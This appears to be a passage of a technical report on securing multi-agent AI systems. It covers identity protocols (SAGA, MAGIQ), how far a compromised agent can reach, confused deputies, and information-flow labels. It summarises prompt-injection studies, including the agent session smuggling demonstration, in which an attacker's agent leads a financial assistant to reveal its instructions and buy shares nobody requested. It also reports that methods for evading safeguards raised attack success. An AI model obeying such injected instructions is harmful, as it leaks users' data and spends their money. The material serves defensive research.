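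The company hosting the Provider can instead monitor it. A separate program records the requests and responses, reads the database directly, and checks that each change matches a request. Monitoring keeps about 95% of SAGA's throughput and detects an attack shortly after it happens, but it requires a trustworthy record of the network traffic and the database.

Users who do not trust the host can audit the Provider themselves, which keeps about 85% of the throughput. They register test agents, revoke one of them, or try a contact that a policy forbids, and see whether the Provider responds correctly. If an auditor makes m checks every δ seconds, the Provider misbehaves on a share α of operations, and each check that meets an attack detects it with probability q, the expected time until detection is:

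δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

With four checks every 15 seconds and q equal to 1, an attacker who corrupts 10% of operations lasts about 44 seconds on average. At 1%, the average is a little over six minutes.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. But an attacker who wants only the company's money needs the Provider to misbehave only between the Reader and the Payer. The auditors' test agents would never detect this, however often they checked. To catch it, the company would have to audit the Payer's own policy, for example by regularly requesting a forbidden contact in the Reader's name.

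Laws and colleagues also propose combining the methods, with Byzantine agreement for sensitive agents and lower-overhead protection for the rest. The average request can then take as little as twice as long as with SAGA. The Payer's owner would have good reason to choose Byzantine agreement.

### Outgoing contact and sub-agents

A SAGA contact policy limits who may contact an agent but not whom the agent may contact. Suppose an attacker registers an agent with a policy that admits everyone. If the Reader's code lets its model choose whom to contact, injected text can make the Reader send confidential documents to the attacker's agent. The Provider releases the one-time key because the attacker's policy permits the contact. The company would have to block this itself, for instance by limiting the Reader's code to a fixed list of destinations. If the identity check worked, the attacker's account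 can be traced to a verified person.

Under SAGA, only people may register agents, so if the Planner starts three Readers for three suppliers, it cannot register them. The Readers either wait for the administrator to register them or use the keys of an existing agent. When an agent copies itself, the copy inherits the original's name and keys.

Sharing a name limits an attacker who makes copies, because the Provider counts one-time keys per name, so a thousand copies of a captured Reader together have the same limit as one. But the administrator cannot cut off one Reader without cutting off the other two, and any token the Planner obtained also works for every sub-agent that has the Planner's keys. Vouching by a parent agent, as in AIP, avoids this by giving each sub-agent its own key and a narrower grant.

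A company could automate registration, because the Provider verifies the person only once. After that, a program could register each agent using the person's passphrase and signing key. The measured computing time is about 0.23 seconds per agent, nearly all of it at the Provider. An attacker who captured the program could register agents in the administrator's name and defeat the protection against A7, so the program should not run on the Planner's machine.

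### MAGIQ and post-quantum keys

SAGA's key exchange uses elliptic curves, as does most of today's TLS. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private keys from the public ones. The US standards agency NIST has drafted a plan to deprecate such methods by 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Key exchanges are already at risk, because an attacker can record them now and break them later. Certificates that expire within hours are less urgent to replace, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the key.

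Replacing SAGA's cryptography with post-quantum equivalents would make its messages much larger. At the middle security level of NIST's 2024 standards, a key-exchange public key takes 1,184 bytes and a signature 3,309, compared with 32 and 64 for common elliptic-curve methods. A batch of 100 signed one-time keys would grow from about 10 kilobytes to about 450. Avizheh and colleagues add that the replacement would not fix the limits of SAGA's policies, so they designed a new protocol.

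MAGIQ keeps the Provider and the registration steps but changes the policies. Each agent has a list of agents it may contact and a list of those that may contact it. Its owner also limits how many sessions the agent may have, how many messages it may send in each, and how long it may stay active. The Provider's approval names both agents, which closes the gap that lets one SAGA agent pass a one-time key to another.

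MAGIQ enforces the message limit with a hash chain, a method from early systems for very small online payments. Suppose the administrator allows the Planner three messages to the Payer:

1. The Planner picks a secret number s₀ and computes s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂), where H is a hash function.
2. The administrator's software signs s₃ and the number 3, and the Payer receives both.
3. The Planner reveals s₂ with its first message, s₁ with its second and s₀ with its third. Each time, the Payer hashes the value and checks that it gets the previous one.

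A fourth message would need a number that hashes to s₀, which nobody can feasibly find. Each hash in the real chain also includes the session's identifier and the Payer's name, so the Planner cannot use the chain with the Mailer. The Payer has its own chain for its replies. If an attacker captures one of the two agents, the other can still enforce both message limits, but only its own time limit.

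An orchestrator that works with several sub-agents can divide one budget among them. With 100 messages and four sub-agents, the Planner makes four chains of 25. The administrator's software builds a Merkle tree from the chains' end values by hashing them in pairs until one value remains, then signs that value. Each sub-agent can use two additional hashes to check that its chain belongs to the tree.

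Setting up a session takes four signatures besides those in TLS: one from the Provider, one from the calling agent, and one from each owner's software. After that, each message needs only a few hashes, which take little compute. Avizheh and colleagues judge the overhead practical in comparison with SAGA's. The design also requires both owners' signing software to be available whenever a session starts. With a hash-based signature method such as XMSS, that software must never use a one-time signing key twice, so restoring it from an old backup could be dangerous.

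MAGIQ is also meant to let an owner prove which agent sent a message, but it seems to give weaker evidence of what a message said than of how many were sent. After the first exchange, the agents protect messages with a shared key. As with macaroons, either agent could have computed a message's authentication code, so the Payer could invent an order and attribute it to the Planner. The Planner's signature on each payment order would settle such a dispute.

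Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ's security in the Universal Composability framework. Such a proof compares a protocol with an ideal version in which a perfectly trusted party enforces every rule, and shows that an attacker gains nothing more from the real one, even when it runs alongside other protocols. Unlike SAGA's proof, this one covers the policies. It still assumes that the owners and their signing software are honest, and that the Provider follows the protocol, though the Provider may try to learn from what it sees. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before they start communicating, so it does not cover a Reader that is compromised by a malicious web page halfway through its session with the Planner.

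## What a compromised agent can still do with a valid identity

A hijacked Reader passes every identity check because its certificate is genuine and its signatures are valid. Its grants also cover the work the company gave it. What the attacker can do depends on which agents accept the Reader's messages and how they act on them.

### Counting an attacker's reach

Suppose the company has grown to one Planner and 19 sub-agents. We can draw each agent as a point, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first accepts calls or replies from the second. An attacker's influence travels against the arrows, so a compromised agent's direct reach is the number of arrows pointing at it.

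Without any checks, each of the 20 agents accepts messages from the other 19, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 sender-receiver pairs. An attacker who compromises one sub-agent can therefore send messages to the other 19 agents, including the Payer.

If the company adds a rule that sub-agents may talk only to the Planner, 38 arrows remain, two for each sub-agent. Only the Planner's arrow now points at the compromised sub-agent, so that sub-agent's direct reach falls from 19 agents to one. This authorization rule depends on authentication, because a sub-agent that could not verify the Planner's identity would have to accept messages from anyone claiming to be the Planner.

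The Planner's job, however, is to act on what sub-agents report. If it does so without checking the reports, the compromised sub-agent can report that the other 18 need new instructions, and the Planner will send them, so the attacker again reaches all 19 agents. The 18 accept the instructions because these come from the Planner, whose signing process signs whatever its code requests.

| Rule | Direct reach of a compromised sub-agent | Indirect reach |
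|---|---|---|
| No checks | 19 | 19 |
| Sub-agents talk only to the Planner, which acts on every report | 1 | 19 |
| Sub-agents talk only to the Planner, which never passes on what a report asks for | 1 | 1 |

A real Planner falls somewhere between the last two rows. Suppose it passes the attacker's instruction to all the others in 5% of tasks. The average reach per task is then 1 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.9 agents. That average is low, but the attacker can try again with every task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

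The Planner and its sub-agents form a star, one of three arrangements that *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compares. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. An attacker at the start of a 20-agent chain could influence the other 19, while one at the end could influence none. Unfortunately, the agent that reads web pages usually comes early, because the others need what it finds.

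In experiments, an attacker's position in the network affected its success rate, but less than the number of agents it could address would suggest. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) made one of six agents an attacker and measured how often the attack had succeeded after ten rounds of exchange. Averaged over six model families, the success rate was 65% with the attacker at the center of a star, 33% when all agents were connected, and 24% with the attacker on the edge of a star. An attacker on the edge can address one agent instead of the five it could address in the fully connected network, a reduction of 80%, but its success rate was only about a quarter lower.

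Counting agents also treats them as equal, although reaching the Payer matters far more than reaching 18 agents that translate text. Still, authentication forces every route to the Payer through the Planner, so the company can concentrate its defenses there, but it doesn't change how the Planner responds to a false report.

### The confused deputy

A Planner that passes on an attacker's instructions is a confused deputy, like the smart-lock agent that opened the door for a search agent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

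Tymshare's compiler kept statistics on which language features people used. To let it write the statistics file, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

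Nobody was impersonated in this case. The operating system correctly identified the compiler, and the compiler had the permission it used. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user running it, with no way to indicate which one it was using for each file.

The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse every file in its directory, because some users had legitimate access to files there. Refusing the billing file by name would not have been enough, because there were other sensitive files and someone would have had to add each new one to the list. The engineers then let programs choose which of the two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

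Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it.

The payment grants described earlier apply this idea, and the Reader has no such grant to hand over. But the Planner holds the clerk's grant, and it chooses a supplier and an amount after reading the Reader's report. The compiler's programmers could at least separate the two files in their code, but a language model receives the clerk's request and the Reader's report as one stream of text and may treat an instruction in the report as if the clerk had written it.

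### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

Many companies would put a reviewing agent between the agent that reads and the agent that acts. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an attacker compromises the reviewer itself. Their system had four agents:

- The Supervisor, ordinary code with no model, passed each task to the others in a fixed order.
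- The Researcher retrieved documents and summarized them.
- The Validator approved or rejected the proposed action.
- The Executor carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the researchers could observe real changes.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition. In the protected condition, before acting, the Executor required a signed token that was valid once and only for that task, and used a policy check written in ordinary code to determine whether the action was permitted on the data in question.

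The two main measures were the unsafe action rate and the judgment bypass rate. The first is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The second is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got past the Validator's review. Earlier studies had mainly examined whether an attacker could deceive an agent, not whether the deception led to a real action. Using both measures separates a compromised review from an unsafe action that the Executor carried out.

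In the attack the researchers call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything without consulting the model. The routine had the signing secret, so it could make valid tokens. This attack is closest to what this report calls a captured host. In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that someone had already approved the task.

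| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Review bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the Validator replaced by a routine that never called a model, the checks reduced unsafe actions from 100% to 0%, even though the Validator remained fully compromised. The 100% bypass rate therefore does not measure model behavior.

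Safin and colleagues then switched on one check at a time. With only the signed token, the Executor carried out every unsafe task, as it had with no protection, but with only the policy check it carried out none. The attacker had the signing secret, so a valid signature did not show whether the action was allowed. The researchers did not test an attacker without the secret, whom the tokens should stop from forging approvals or reusing old ones.

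The false approval in a document never led to an unsafe action, even with the Executor's checks off, but it led the Validator to block about half of the safe tasks. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company would have succeeded. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 59.3% to 49.1% with the checks on, probably by chance, since the checks can only block more tasks.

To reduce this disruption, the researchers added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer was another call to the same model, instructed to remove any claim that another agent had already reviewed or approved the task. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, or from about 18 of the 36 in each run to fewer than three. The Validator also became slightly less cautious and wrongly approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, or one of 24 per run, but the Executor's checks blocked those too.

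In a separate test, the Observer correctly classified all 60 clean documents and all 60 containing the false approval, which the researchers attribute to how conspicuous the claim was. A more plausible claim would probably get past the Observer more often.

The results also call for caution because all the agents ran on a single model, Gemma 4 31B, and the comparison of token and policy check used one seed. The main policy came from the same labels that defined which tasks were unsafe, so its perfect score shows only that the Executor enforced what it was given. A separate policy, which listed permitted actions and data without reference to those labels, also stopped every unsafe action. But the same group wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, whereas a real company's policy would contain mistakes.

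Signatures did much better in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, the six-agent study mentioned earlier, which used models from 2024. Signing each message and recording its earlier contributors cut the success rate of injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising, because a hijacked agent's code would normally sign whatever its model wrote. The record of contributors may account for some of the drop, but the study does not separate its effect from that of signing. The success rate of injection through tool outputs, which carry no agent signature, stayed at 43%, and that of attacks spreading through the orchestrator fell only from 28% to 18%.

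### Instructions hidden in an authenticated session

An attacker can also be a legitimate party to the conversation. In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described agent session smuggling, which exploits A2A agents' ability to exchange many messages within one task and remember the earlier ones.

In the demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passes the request to a research assistant run by the attacker. Before answering, the research assistant sends follow-up messages. The financial assistant's model treats them as part of the task and responds. The research assistant then returns the news summary, which is all the user would normally see.

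In the first of Unit 42's two demonstrations, harmless-looking questions led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the smuggled messages made it buy ten shares the user had not asked for.

A malicious peer can use a model to adapt each message to the victim's previous reply, whereas a malicious web page has to contain its whole attack in advance. Every message arrives over a connection that the victim opened to the agent it meant to contact, so mutual TLS would succeed and any signature on the research assistant's card would be valid. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not observed the attack outside its own tests. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, since the attacker must first get a malicious agent into the conversation.

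Message limits such as MAGIQ's would cap the length of such a conversation, but a purchase can be made in a short one. Unit 42's log has only four entries between the financial assistant's request and the final answer, and they include the purchase.

### Policy checks at the point of action

The most direct defense is a policy check like the one in Safin and colleagues' Executor, in code that the agent cannot bypass. It examines the proposed action and its target but never reads the documents or messages that led to the action, so nothing written in them can change how it applies its rules. For the financial assistant, a rule could allow a purchase only if the user's own request named the share and the amount. The authorization broker described earlier makes the same kind of decision based on a grant.

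Rules of this kind limit an agent to its role, but an attacker can still do damage within that role, for example by making the Reader return a false invoice. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, giving each agent only the tools for its role stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. But injection through tool outputs still succeeded in 34% of attempts, and injection between agents succeeded as often as before.

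Even if the payment service takes the account number from the company's own supplier record, the amount can still be false. If the Reader reports that Alder's invoice is for 480 euros when it is really for 48, a limit of 500 euros will not catch the error. The policy check would need a record showing that the amount came from a stranger's web page.

### Labels that track where data came from

Information-flow control supplies that knowledge by attaching a label to each piece of data and updating the labels as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that does this for a single agent. Extended to the example, it would work as follows:

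1. The Reader fetches a page from Alder's website, and the code around the model labels the page "untrusted".
2. The Reader's model writes a summary. The summary is also untrusted, because its input was.
3. The Planner's model reads the summary together with the clerk's trusted request. Anything it produces from then on is untrusted.
4. The Planner orders a payment. The payment tool accepts only decisions made from trusted data, so the code blocks the order or asks a clerk.

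FIDES's code does not try to detect attacks, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. Without the rules, attacks succeeded.

The idea is closely related to Hardy's problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines when a program is free of such attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data not influence trusted decisions.

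The code also blocks honest payments, because the Planner cannot find out what Alder is owed without reading something from outside. The labels spread quickly because nobody can reliably determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report a loss of up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo under such strict rules.

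FIDES reduces the loss by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. It stores the text under a variable name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools can read them and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a number. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

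A person can also endorse data, which means declaring it trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the agent reads the email as untrusted, a person has to approve ten actions, but if the person checks and endorses the email first, one decision is enough. Their agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. But endorsement covers everything in the text, so a person who overlooks a hidden instruction approves that too.

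When several agents work together, the labels have to survive each hand-over. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) carries them along with every message and delegation, and holds back irreversible actions until code has examined the whole path. Across four tests, the average success rate of attacks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. With SafeFlow, between 4.6% and 7.2% of harmless tasks were wrongly blocked, compared with 0.8% to 2.2% without it, and each harmful workflow took 8.8 seconds longer. Some attacks probably got through because SafeFlow relies on a language model to assign labels and reconstruct what happened. Rewriting the requests with known methods for evading safeguards raised the attack success rate to as much as 32.3%.

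A compromised agent could also remove a label from data, or attach a genuine "trusted" label taken from other data. In *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), the software layer that runs the tools signs each label with a key the agents never see. The layer also keeps its own record of which untrusted data has entered each agent's context. It checks that record when an agent requests a sensitive action, so reusing a valid label from other data does not help.

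Yocam and colleagues tested this with instructions hidden in images, which became readable only when a tool decoded them. All 24 attacks succeeded without a defense, 62.5% succeeded against a filter that searched for suspicious words, and none succeeded against the signed labels. Unsigned labels worked equally well inside one program but failed when a label passed through a compromised agent. The signed labels at first blocked a third of the legitimate tasks, but adding a recorded procedure for declaring data trusted restored completion to 100%.

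The guarantee holds only if every exchange passes through the trusted layer. An attacker who has captured the Reader's host and can connect directly to the Planner can send it unlabeled text. The Planner therefore has to reject anything that does not come through the trusted layer, and it needs authentication to tell that layer from the Reader.

Identity can also make labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents from an authenticated source might justify less restrictive labels. For example, if the supplier's Biller signs an invoice, the invoice could be labeled "from Alder" instead of "untrusted", and a rule could let data with that label set only the amount of a payment to Alder. An attacker who captured the Biller could then overcharge the company, but could not use the invoice to send money elsewhere.

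### A second, independent approval

The company could require two approvals for a payment, so that an attacker has to compromise both approvers. If each independently misses 10% of false invoices, about 1% will get past both. But if they use the same model and read the same poisoned summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the combined rate could remain close to 10%. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts, search tools and sources as reasons agreement between agents can overstate the evidence.

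To be independent, the approver should get its information from a different source. For example, the Planner could take the amount from the Reader's summary while a second program takes it from the purchase order the company wrote. Verified identities help by preventing one compromised agent from giving both approvals under different names.

An orchestrator can still ignore a second opinion or ask for it too late. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators often followed a risky sub-agent even when another contradicted it. Instructing the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the supporting software returned enough of the sub-agents' evidence to it. In one case, the orchestrator let a sub-agent run a malicious cleaning program and had another sub-agent check the result only after the files were gone. Code should therefore enforce the order, so that the payment service refuses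 to pay until it has both approvals.

For the most sensitive actions, Unit 42 recommends approval by a person through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a notification on the person's phone. The approval request should come from a fixed template filled with the actual payee, account number and amount, because a hijacked Planner that writes the request itself can describe a payment to the attacker as a routine bill.

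Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve without reading. Policy checks and labels can reduce these requests by settling the clear cases. For example, the clerk would see only first payments to a new account, not every monthly bill.

### Whom to cut off and which actions to undo

Unit 42 notes that checking credentials does not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent, but it still rules out impersonation and makes a reliable record of interactions possible.

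Suppose the company discovers at noon that a web page hijacked the Reader at 9:40, and each of the 20 agents has sent 50 messages that morning. If agents could send messages under one another's names, investigators would have to suspect all 1,000 messages and perhaps stop all 20 agents. With verified names, they can block the Reader and start with the messages it has sent since 9:40, at most 50. They can then find the tasks in which the Planner used those messages, and the payments, emails and database changes that followed.

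The receiving agents should keep this record, because an attacker on the Reader's host can alter the Reader's own logs. Each entry needs the sender's verified name, the task and a hash of the message.

The investigators also have to trace a fraudulent order back past the agent that sent it. The Payer correctly logs the Planner as the source of the order, but if the company stopped there, it would shut down the Planner, and with it all the agents' work, while the hijacked Reader kept its certificate.

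The Reader's name also doesn't identify the web page that started the attack. If the company restarts the Reader and sends it back to that page, the attack may succeed again, and other agents that read the page may also be affected. Data-origin labels can identify the page if they record its address and not only that it was untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' behavior, describes this as connecting the sources of data, the transformations it went through, and the actions that used it.

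Few experiments test this kind of tracing. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations of the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty of them recorded everything the agents did, but only one explicitly reported how the events depended on one another. Recovery has also received less attention than prevention. Once an attacker's influence has spread to stored notes, credentials or newly created agents, blocking the original agent does not remove it, so the company has to find and repair each one. It can restore a false account number in the supplier table from the log, but it may not be able to recover a completed payment, and it cannot take back a confidential document that the Mailer has sent.

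The options also depend on who runs the affected agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company can block any agent in its own system, replace the agent's keys and inspect its records. If the compromised agent is the supplier's Biller, the company can refuse its connections and list what it sent, but only the supplier can repair the Biller or find out which other customers received false invoices.
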